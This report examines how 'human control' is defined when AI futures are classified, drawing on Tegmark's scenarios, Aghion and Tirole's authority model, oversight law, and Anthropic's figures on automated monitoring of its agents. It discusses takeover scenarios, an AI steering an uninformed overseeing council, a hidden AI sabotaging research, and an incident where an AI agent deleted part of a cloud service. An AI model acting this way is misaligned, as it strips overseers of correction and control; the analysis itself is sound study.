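# Defining human control when classifying AI futures

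## How AI futures are sorted by human control

Writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence often list possible futures, such as one in which humans use powerful AI as a tool, one that an AI governs, and one with no humans left. A common way to sort these futures is by how much control humans keep. The part of a classification that does this is its *control axis*, which may be a scale from no control to full control or a column with entries such as "humans" and "AI". Authors seldom define "control", but the word has several meanings, and a future that scores high under one can score low under another.

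A recent chart in Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page of interactive graphics, plots AI futures by how much control humans retain (horizontal axis) and how well humans fare (vertical axis). It shows 26 forms of coexistence between humans and AI, from an "egalitarian utopia" to a "cosmic coalition", and readers can add 8 routes to an AI takeover, for a total of 34 futures. Globaia concludes from how the scenarios cluster on the chart that most involve surrendering control, and adds that the bad scenarios are the ones nobody can reverse.

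Neither the introduction to the chart nor the summary beneath it defines control or gives a rule for deciding how far along the axis a future belongs. The wording also shifts between control that "humanity" keeps and control that "humans" retain. A world run by a few hundred people might count as one where humans retain control, but not as one where humanity keeps it. Globaia gives no warning about these ambiguities in the control axis, but it does give a similar warning for another chart on the same page, which collects estimates of p(doom), the informal name for the probability that advanced AI ends badly. It warns that the people quoted are answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. The shape of each marker shows which question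 the person answered.

The claim about "most scenarios" is a count, so it depends on which futures are listed. Globaia applies it to the 26 forms of coexistence in one place and to all 34 futures in another. For the 26, the claim requires surrendered control in at least 14. For the 34, it requires at least 18, but if all 8 takeover routes count as surrendered control, only 10 forms of coexistence have to count as well. Neither count measures probability. Adding five more varieties of AI dictatorship to the chart would raise the share of futures without human control but wouldn't make any of them more likely. The count may also change with the definition of control.

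An older list describes its scenarios more fully. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios, most of which concern superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He introduces them with seven questions for the reader, including whether humans or machines should be in control. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each scenario in one line for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. Tegmark's closing summary groups the twelve by what happens to superintelligence and to humanity, rather than by control.

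| What happens | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Humans force a superintelligence to coexist with them | Enslaved god |
| Superintelligence coexists with humans because its goals allow for them | Libertarian utopia, protector god, benevolent dictator, zookeeper |
| An AI prevents any further superintelligence | Gatekeeper |
| Humans ban the research | 1984 |
| Humanity loses the technology | Reversion |
| Nobody has an incentive to build superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia |
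| AIs replace humans | Conquerors, descendants |
| Humans die out and nothing replaces them | Self-destruction |

The chapter refers to control throughout, but not always in the same sense. In the egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark takes from a novel by Marshall Brain, humans have abolished property, robots make whatever anyone asks for, and people are the "masters of their own destiny". They also wear neural implants connected to computers that can switch off a person's muscles when a crime seems imminent. Humanity may therefore control its future collectively even though individuals do not always control their own bodies. Tegmark writes that the protector god, a hidden AI that looks after people, preserves the *feeling* of control. He also ranks three of the futures run by a free superintelligence according to which human needs the AI serves: meaning and purpose under the protector god,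 education and fun under the benevolent dictator, and little beyond food and safety under the zookeeper, which keeps some humans much as people keep pandas. That ordering belongs on Globaia's vertical axis. On the horizontal axis, the three might be close together or far apart, depending on what control means.

Other classifications leave out human control. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list on an internet forum, groups its entries by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad human-level ability or more) exists and whether humans die. Two entries both describe humans building an AGI that turns them into paper clips, and differ only in whether the AGI is conscious. That difference matters to anyone who cares about conscious experience, but a control axis would place both futures at the same point.

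*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes five extreme cases. In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls. In Futurama, AI brings a change on the scale of the industrial revolution but remains a tool in human hands, and its effects are good on balance. AI-Dystopia starts from similar technical assumptions, but surveillance grows, jobs vanish and a tiny elite gets rich. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves until they resemble an alien civilisation, and they treat humans as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse, AIs of that kind wipe humans out. The worlds differ partly in how capable AI becomes and partly in whether the result is good. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that the second is a matter of judgement, since some people could call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where a world of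 cyborgs would fit, Aaronson answered that it depended on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

Sorting these five scenarios by human control would tend to put Singularia beside Paperclipalypse, because in both the AIs determine humans' fate. It might also separate AI-Dystopia from Futurama on grounds other than misery, since Aaronson and Barak list people's ability to refuse or subvert orders among the things lost in AI-Dystopia. This is an argument for including a control axis, since it would capture something that a scale from good to bad leaves out.

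Policy scenarios tend to use other variables. *The future of AI*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts five scenarios by the speed of AI progress (fast or gradual) and by whether a single dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings. Control is not one of the sorting variables, but the study's main conclusions include two risks that involve it. Humanity may lose control of AI systems if technical safeguards fail, and power may become concentrated among those who control models, chips and data centres. In one ending of the scenario called Big AI, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. The danger in that ending is the firms' power over everyone else, not an AI that disobeys its makers. In the darker ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks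 the safeguards on a freely available model, uncensored copies circulate, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Nobody can recall the copies, so people cannot undo this future even though no AI has taken over. It therefore does not fit well on a chart that treats irreversible loss and AI takeover as the same region.

### What a control axis has to specify

The claim that "humans keep control" is incomplete unless it specifies who has control, what they control, what counts as controlling it, and over what period.

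It matters which humans are in control, because "humans" may mean one ruler, a company, an electorate or the whole species. *Collective control* is control that a group, which may be all of humanity, holds by acting through a shared procedure. *Individual control* is one person's control over their own life or over shared outcomes. Tegmark points out that a superintelligence confined under human command could produce anything from a world without disease, poverty and crime to a brutal regime in which the AI's owners have others worship them. A chart that lists only "humans" and "AI" would classify those two worlds the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, a public questionnaire tied to Tegmark's book, asks who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and answering only "humans" leaves most of that question unanswered.

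Human control can be over something as small as a daily routine or as large as the long-run direction of civilisation. Under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, the AI divides the Earth into sectors, including ones for art, wildlife, parties and many religions. People may move between sectors, and they have more choice in how to live than most people today. But they have no say in the universal rules, which forbid weapons and any population growth the AI thinks unsustainable. A classification based on control over one's own life will therefore place this world differently from one based on control over the laws, and both are valid. *There are two critical uncertainties as we imagine 2040 scenarios*, a November 2023 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, concerns control over one's own life, warning of a world where most people cannot control or understand how AI affects theirs.

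Most of the disagreement comes from the test. Four candidates recur, and each names a different fact about the world:

- *formal authority*, the recognised right, in law or by rule, to make or approve a decision;
- *effective steering*, which means setting aims and reliably getting outcomes that fit them, whoever holds the formal right;
- *counterfactual influence*, or how much the outcome would have differed had humans wanted or done something else;
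- *reversibility*, the practical ability to undo a decision, or to replace whoever or whatever makes it.

The feeling of control that the protector god preserves is none of these. It depends on what people believe, and a sufficiently skilful AI could create it even where all the other tests fail. Surveys can blur the tests as easily as charts can. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, reports that 56 percent of the experts it asked about AI's future role expect advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" decisions on a large scale. A weather forecast influences decisions and a satnav guides them, but neither controls them as a prison governor controls who leaves the building. We can tell from the figure that these experts expect AI to matter a great deal, but not where the future they expect belongs on a control axis.

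Period is the easiest of the four to forget, because a point on a chart doesn't show a date. Humans might decide everything until they switch on a superintelligence and nothing afterwards. Tegmark argues that humans could not affect the plans of an arriving alien civilisation, but would have great influence over the outcome if they built an AI civilisation themselves. They would exert that influence when they created the AI. Anyone defining the axis has to decide whether it still counts as control a thousand years later. Humans could also lose control gradually. Tegmark doubts that his libertarian utopia would last, since superintelligent AIs could persuade humans to sell their land piece by piece. He also suspects that the noble goals of people who command a confined AI might turn into horrible ones within a few generations. Someone charting such futures could score them by their opening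 decades, their average or their final state.

The phrase "humans keep control" doesn't specify who holds control, which test of control applies, what they control, or over what period. Three kinds of holder (one person, a group, or humanity) and four tests give twelve readings, or twenty-four if the object of control can be either the AI or the future. Different periods add further readings. Some readings are more sensible than others, but two people who classify the same future differently may be using different readings and not disagree about the future itself.

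### Control over AI and control over the future

Discussions of AI risk often conflate two kinds of control, though in practice people can have one without the other. *Control over AI* is people's ability to direct an AI system, restrain it or switch it off. *Control over the future* is their ability to shape what happens to the world, which also depends on things other than AI.

Tegmark makes a related distinction when he writes that sorting out the control issue requires knowing both how well humans can control an AI and how much the AI can itself control. An AI that ignores every instruction but operates only a thermostat takes very little control away from people, while an equally disobedient AI that runs the power grid, the courts and the army takes away nearly all of it. Human control over the future therefore shrinks roughly with the product of how hard the AI is to direct and how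 much it controls, so an AI must be both hard to direct and widely powerful before its disobedience determines how the world goes.

People can fully control their machines and still lose control of events. Tegmark considers several superintelligent AIs, each obedient to its own human owners, whose rivalry tempts one side to strike first. The result may be a war that none of the owners intended. His self-destruction scenario doesn't require advanced AI. Humans could hold all the launch keys and still start an accidental nuclear war that almost nobody wants. He thinks it highly unlikely that the chance of such a war is as low as one in a thousand a year. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent.

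The opposite combination, control over the future without control over the AI, is harder to picture but conceivable. Suppose people deliberate for decades about the world they want, build a superintelligence with exactly that world as its goal, and give up the means to stop it. From then on, they have no control over the AI. Whether they control the future is debatable and depends on the test of control and the period considered.

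A chart that includes futures without superintelligence has to be about control over the future, because those futures have no superintelligence to control. Tegmark's list has four of them (egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion and self-destruction), and Globaia's chart has at least one if its egalitarian utopia resembles his. However, "losing control" usually suggests an AI that has stopped obeying. A reader who applies that meaning to a chart of futures will misplace those in which AI obeys but most people are still powerless.

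### The nine test scenarios

This report tests each definition against nine futures. Six come from Tegmark, with his details kept. The seventh, prosperous gradual disempowerment, comes from wider writing on AI risk. The last two are invented and simpler, because Tegmark's futures differ in many ways at once, in wealth, surveillance, secrecy and the number of AIs, which makes it hard to tell which feature drives a judgement about control. None of the nine ends in human extinction, because a test of human control can't apply to a world without humans.

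- *Enslaved god.* Humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth far beyond anything they could manage alone. To be safe, they may limit themselves to inventions that they can understand and build on their own. Tegmark leaves open who these humans are and how they govern themselves.

- *Benevolent dictator.* A single superintelligence runs the world by strict rules, with the aim of making humans flourish as it understands flourishing. Everyone wears a device that can watch, sedate or kill the wearer; poverty, disease and nearly all crime are gone, and most people approve. Those who would like more say in shaping society keep quiet, because a challenge would be suicidal.

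- *Protector god.* An almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI hides so well that many people doubt its existence. It lets humans make most of their own decisions and improves their fate through small interventions that look like luck, such as averting an accidental nuclear war. It also lets some preventable suffering happen so as not to give itself away.

- *Gatekeeper.* Humans build a superintelligence with one goal, to prevent the creation of another while interfering as little as it can. It may discourage researchers who try, sabotage their work or erase their memories of it. It is indifferent to everything else that humans do, and would not stop them from causing great suffering or going extinct.

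- *Libertarian utopia.* Humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and many superintelligent AIs live side by side under a system whose only rule is the protection of private property. The AIs are vastly richer than the humans, and nobody else can challenge their power. Some humans live in zones of their own, where they have banned advanced machines and the sale of property to non-humans.

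- *1984.* A worldwide surveillance state run by humans bans certain kinds of AI research, and superintelligence never arrives. No single person has extraordinary power: it lies with a bureaucracy whose rules nobody is able to change or challenge. The state lasts for many millennia and has deleted the very idea of superintelligence from its records.

- *Prosperous gradual disempowerment.* No AI seizes anything. Firms, governments and households hand over one task after another because AI does each of them better and more cheaply, until the economy and the state no longer depend on human work or human judgement. Elections, laws and property titles remain in place, and people live well throughout, but bit by bit they lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which is what *disempowerment* means.

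- *The approving council.* An AI drafts every public decision, and none takes effect until a council of humans has signed it. The council may refuse. It has no staff of its own to check a draft or to write a different one.

- *The dismissible administrator.* An AI makes every public decision for a fixed term, and no human signs anything. Citizens can replace it. They also keep a trained human civil service, which could do the work in its place.

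## Control as formal authority: who has the right to decide

Formal authority is the recognised right to make, approve or veto a decision. On a control axis that uses this definition, a future counts as human-controlled if humans have the final legal say, meaning that nobody else has the right to overrule them. Who drafts or understands the decision doesn't affect the classification.

The right to decide varies in strength. A person who makes a decision may pick any option. A person who approves it can only accept or refuse what someone else proposes, but nothing happens until they act. A veto is weaker because the decision goes ahead unless the veto holder objects in time. All three count as control under the sorting rule.

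Formal authority also depends on other people accepting it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) quote Herbert Simon's definition, under which a boss has authority over a worker who lets the boss choose what the worker does, within limits the worker accepts. By this standard, an AI that secretly arranges events has no formal authority, however much it achieves, because nobody has agreed to let it decide.

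### The case for the definition, and its use in law

Formal authority is the easiest of the four tests to observe. An observer can find out whether a council must sign a law before it takes effect by reading the constitution and checking that officials follow it. It is harder to find out whether the council's wishes shape what happens, because the observer would have to know what the council wished and what would have happened otherwise. Formal authority also shows a court or an electorate whom to hold responsible if a human signed, even when that person relied on a machine.

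Legislators already use this idea, though their texts require less than people often assume. The best-known example is *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines. It mainly regulates design, by requiring providers to build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

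Those provisions do not generally require a human to make or approve each decision. Article 14 requires this only for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even then, the requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. For most high-risk systems, then, the article gives human overseers something close to a veto.

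California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In a California Senate press release, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, called for AI to remain "a tool controlled by humans". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

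The law therefore permits a dismissal decided almost entirely by a machine. The reviewer may consult personnel files or interview witnesses, but may also use only the data that produced the machine's output. Rechecking a score against that data can expose a calculation error, but is unlikely to show that the data left out something important. An earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the enacted version doesn't. The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over the phrase.

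The law assigns responsibility clearly. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in such a decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Formal authority works well for deciding who must answer for a dismissal, but it is a much weaker measure of how much a human shaped that dismissal.

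### How a right to decide becomes a rubber stamp

Aghion and Tirole explain why formal authority, the right to decide, can differ from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal rights over a board of directors but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, but these executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

Their model has two parties: a principal, who holds the formal right to decide, and an agent, who advises her. They can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects look identical until someone investigates, and for each party at least one would be bad enough that neither would choose at random. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project would bring, and the agent has probability *e*. Each party's probability depends on how much effort that party puts in.

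If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because she expects it to be better than nothing and can't identify anything better. The agent then has real authority, and the principal has only formal authority. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The approving council fits this model closely. The council is the principal, and the AI that drafts its decisions is the agent. Suppose the council understands the options behind a draft 5 percent of the time (*E* = 0.05) and the AI understands them 90 percent of the time (*e* = 0.9). These numbers are illustrative, but an *E* this low is plausible for a council with no staff.

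| Whose choice prevails | Formula | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The council's | *E* | 5% |
| The AI's | (1 − *E*)*e* | 85.5% |
| Nobody's, since neither is informed | (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 9.5% |

Even the 5 percent may be too high. An informed principal in the model can substitute her own project, but the council has nobody to write a different draft, so it can only refuse a proposal it understands and dislikes.

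How bad this is for the council depends on how closely its preferences match the AI's. Aghion and Tirole represent the match with a number, α, which in their simplest case, where only two projects are worth considering, is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. The probability that the council gets the project it would have chosen is then *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. That is about 73 percent if α is 0.8 and 22 percent if α is 0.2. The council has the same legal right in both worlds, so a chart based on formal authority would put both worlds at the same point.

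Counting refusals wouldn't distinguish the attentive council from the passive one either. A council overrules the AI only when the council is informed, the AI has a proposal, and the two disagree, which happens with probability *Ee*(1 − α). The passive council, with *E* = 0.05 and α = 0.8, overrules the AI 0.9 percent of the time. An attentive council that studies nearly everything (*E* = 0.9) and almost always agrees with the AI (α = 0.99) overrules it 0.8 percent of the time.

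Aghion and Tirole say *E* falls with overload, urgent deadlines and the number of superiors, since each of many superiors gains less from looking into a matter. They also mention the outside examiners of a thesis, who usually have to accept it if they took no part until it was finished. The council is in much the same position with every draft.

### What people do with the right to overrule

Experiments suggest that people with the right to overrule an AI may still follow its wrong advice, even when they can see the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists could see the images and were free to reject any suggestion. When the suggestion was right, about 80 percent of their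 assessments were correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 45 percent.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found more encouraging results in real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the call itself and other records as well as the score.

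Most of the test scenarios involve an AI that outperforms its overseers in every area, and neither study did. But both studies show that the same formal right can be worth very different amounts, depending on the holder's skill and what else the holder knows.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving faulty algorithms an appearance of legitimacy. He proposed that agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, show that any planned oversight works, and submit the case to democratic review. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea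 and stop worrying once a human is checking.

Green's criticism is about what oversight achieves. Someone who defines control as formal authority could accept all of it and still say that humans are in control but exercising it badly. This position is consistent, but it makes "humans keep control" a much less reassuring description of a future than it sounds.

### Supervision at an AI company

Recent figures from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, show how far work can move to an AI while formal authority stays the same. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an "R&D Automation Index" of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

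"Leads" is AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

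IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out these tasks, and separate Claude graders assigned the automation levels.

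The 26 percent is thus Anthropic's own figure, and its own model did the grading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Outsiders can check only part of the wider evidence. The research organisation METR had extensive access to study how much AI speeds up research at the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

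If the figure is roughly right, the share of measured work that AI leads rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August. Under the formal definition, humans controlled all of the measured work in both months, because no task was at the level where humans are no longer involved, so a control axis based on formal authority would have shown no change.

"Supervises" can also mean many things. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. The system flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so roughly one in every one to two million reaches a human. People also oversee the tasks they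 assign, but machines now do most of the checking.

People may exercise more of their authority when they set a task than when they review the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. So a supervisor may rarely intervene because they gave good instructions, rather than because they don't know the subject.

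### Whether an unused right still counts

The main objection to the definition is that someone can have formal authority without influencing what happens. In Britain, for example, a bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and few people would say that the monarch controls legislation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A right that never helps its holder achieve anything would not count as control in that sense.

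Defenders of the definition can reply that a right may matter even when no one uses it. An adviser who knows that someone has the right to refuse proposals has a reason to avoid ones that person would refuse, so the absence of refusals might show that the right is working. This is a good reply, but it has limits, which Aghion and Tirole's model helps to show.

In the model, the principal's right to decide affects how hard the agent works. When she has the right, the agent's reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − *E*, where *E* is the probability that she is informed, because his findings count only if she is uninformed. When he has the right, it is proportional to 1 − β*E*, where β is the share of his best payoff that he gets if her favourite project goes ahead. With β = 0.5 and *E* held fixed, her right lowers the reward from 0.75 to 0.5 if she is informed half the time, from 0.975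 to 0.95 if she is informed 5 percent of the time, and not at all if she is never informed. An unused right therefore affects behaviour, but only to the extent that its holder might be able to use it. The effect can also be unwelcome, since here it makes the agent less diligent without bringing his proposals closer to what she wants.

A footnote in the paper gives the defender of formal authority a better argument. Suppose one of the projects worth considering would harm the principal. Even if she can't tell which one, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent proves it isn't the harmful one. Her right to decide then protects her from the worst outcome, even if she learns nothing else about the projects. This works only if the agent's evidence is what Aghion and Tirole call *hard* information, which the other party can verify at no cost.

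The approving council has no staff to check a draft, so most of what the AI tells it will be *soft* information, which it can't verify. It could refuse every draft if it came to believe that the AI's proposals were harmful on average. That protects it against an adviser that is obviously bad, but does little against one whose proposals are mostly good and occasionally harmful in ways that only an expert would notice. Refusing everything is also more harmful in government than in the model, where doing nothing has a value of zero, because a state that approves no budget soon can't pay anyone.

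The AI might not help the council to understand more, either. In the model, an agent without formal authority gains from making the principal better informed only if β is greater than *e*. With *e* = 0.9, the AI would have a reason to explain the alternatives only if the council's favourite option gave it more than 90 percent of its best payoff. This assumes that the AI has interests of its own, like the human employee in the model. An AI built to explain its drafts fully might do so anyway, but the council's understanding would then come mostly from how the AI was built rather than from the council's right to sign.

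The council's world meets the formal definition of human control. The council has the final say, and its members can fairly be held to account for what they sign. But the classification would be the same if they understood 95 percent of the drafts instead of 5 percent. Giving the council a competent staff would probably increase human control more than any change to its legal powers, yet the formal definition can't capture that improvement.

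### The other scenarios under this rule

The protector god future also counts as human-controlled under this rule, because people make the laws and sign the treaties. The hidden AI can prevent a war, but nobody has given it the right to do so. Prosperous gradual disempowerment counts as human-controlled too, because elections, laws and property titles survive, no matter how little people decide in practice.

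The enslaved god scenario also counts as human-controlled, because the AI's owners have the right to command it, whether they are an elected assembly or a single tyrant. In the 1984 scenario, human officials hold every office. No one can change the rules they apply, but no AI has the right to change them either, so humans still have the final say.

In the gatekeeper scenario, humans are in control of everything except, possibly, whether to create another superintelligence. If the gatekeeper's builders gave it a recognised right to block this, an AI has the final say on the matter. If they simply built it and let it sabotage the research, humans still have the legal right to build another superintelligence but are unable to do so. The same events could happen in both versions, with only the law being different.

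In the libertarian utopia, each owner has the final say over their own property, so no one has it over everything. Humans have formal authority in their own zones, and the AIs have it over the far larger share they own. This scenario belongs somewhere in the middle of the axis, and its position would shift as land was sold.

Applied to each decision, the rule clearly puts only two futures on the AI side: the benevolent dictator, which makes the universal rules itself, and the dismissible administrator, whose decisions need no human signature. Counting the citizens' right to dismiss the administrator as the final say would move that future to the human side. Otherwise, the rule oddly gives control to a council that can't check what it signs but not to citizens who have a trained civil service ready to take over.

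## Control as effective steering: whether outcomes follow human aims

The approving council has the legal right to govern but decides very little. On a control axis based on effective steering, humans control a future to the extent that they set aims and reliably get outcomes that fit them, whoever holds the formal power to decide.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set and get goals". The goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and whoever has control must be able to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

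Each qualification in the definition excludes something. Nobody can control a project that breaks the laws of physics, such as travelling faster than light. Someone who wins a fair lottery gets what they wanted but didn't control the draw, because the same plan would nearly always fail. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, although people want the sun to rise, because it would rise whatever they did. The sunrise case matters most for classifying AI futures, because people may get exactly what they want without having had any part in bringing it about.

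Chin and colleagues let the context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". An engineer may require equipment to work 95 percent of the time, but no similar figure exists for a government that wants to make policies voters like.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish being in control of one goal from being in control generally. A person is in control of a goal if they have some means available that would reliably achieve it. They are in control generally if they set only plausible goals and choose means that work for each. This creates a problem for anyone building a control axis, because people can pass the general test by wanting very little. Two people might each achieve nine in ten of their goals, but one wants to change careers, move abroad and get a tax law repealed, while the other wants only everyday things such as lunch. Most people would say that the first has far more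 control. Chin and colleagues note that wealth widens the range of goals a person can plausibly pursue, and a control axis would have to measure that range as well as the success rate.

### Four requirements for control

Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity*, which sets a goal, from the *system* it uses to achieve that goal. In one of their examples, the entity is a delivery company, and its system consists of trucks, drivers, managers and pay schemes. The company has to meet four requirements to be in control.

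To stay in control, a delivery company must be able to *set and reset goals*. Its main goal is to deliver parcels on time and at a reasonable cost. If bad weather closes a road, it has to give up the goal of sending a truck that way and choose another, such as using different transport or delivering late. If it kept sending trucks to the closed road, it would lose control of its main goal because it refused to change a minor one.

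Effective steering also needs a working *control loop*, which means repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. A failure at any step breaks the loop. A driver with the sun in his eyes can't see the obstacle ahead, a drunk driver may see it but not decide to avoid it, and a driver whose brakes have failed sees it and decides to brake but still hits it.

*Requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A delivery company can send another truck if one crashes, but it doesn't have enough capacity to cope if an earthquake stops most of its drivers from working. Capacity counts only if the company would use it, so spare trucks don't help if its own rules keep them in the garage.

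The last requirement is *goal alignment*. Drivers have their own goals, and the company needs those goals to fit with its own wherever the two interact. The company can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar, but not a wish to steal the load. A driver who steals the load stays in control of his own goals, while the company loses control of its goals. Badly chosen incentives can have the same effect. If the company pays a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan every parcel and then keep it.

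Formal authority covers only part of this list. An electorate with the right to choose its laws can set goals, but it may not know whether officials are carrying out those laws, and the officials may lack the means or motive to do so.

### Control that nobody holds

Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, although people often talk about control as though it passed from one to the other. Their examples include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. A court that can examine ten suspicious documents may not be able to examine ten thousand. If it can't, it no longer does its job reliably, and its judges have lost control even though no AI has taken over their role. Chin and colleagues also describe an incident in December 2025 in which an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing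 an outage of more than 13 hours. Many organisations could not pursue their goals during the outage, though the agent was not running them.

A scale from "humans" to "AI" has no place for a world in which nobody steers. Placing that world nearer the AI end would be wrong, because its AIs may have no aims for society or, like the humans, may be unable to achieve the aims they have.

Conversely, people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI, much as the company gets its parcels delivered by setting routes, pay and penalties and leaving the driving to the drivers. Chin and colleagues also mention a shepherd who uses a dog to control a flock without controlling every sheep. Closer control can even backfire. A manager who dictates every step to skilled staff may stop them from finding the solution the manager wanted.

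Humans could therefore stop directing what AIs do from moment to moment and still have effective steering, but only if they could set new goals and notice and correct outcomes that drifted. In the earlier case, people build a superintelligence to create exactly the world they want and then give up the means to stop it. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, they are in control when they make the choice but not afterwards, because they can't set another goal.

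### Tracking and tracing

A related account of control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that the use of lethal force should remain under "meaningful human control", but they lacked a theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

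*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behavior would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. Good results don't prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error because nearly all the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf. For the same reason, they say that a system that doesn't track human reasons is not under meaningful human control, even if it achieves morally worthy human goals.

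*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon fails the tracing condition because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

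Like the account of control as setting and getting goals, this one doesn't require a human to approve each action, and it allows control to serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why the commander is guilty.

They differ on whether control requires understanding. The delivery company can achieve its goals with trucks that none of its staff could design. The owners of the enslaved god could likewise set and achieve goals, as long as their commands reliably produced what they intended. But if none of the AI's designers or owners were in a position to understand what it could do, the tracing condition would fail.

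The tracking condition also doesn't specify which reasons count, and the choice can change how a future is classified. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes *proximal* reasons, which are narrow and close in time to an action, such as the intention to send this email, from more distant, general ones. A system can respond perfectly to proximal reasons but fail to respond to the more general ones. For example, an AI assistant might carry out every request correctly and still leave its user, after ten years, with a career they never wanted.

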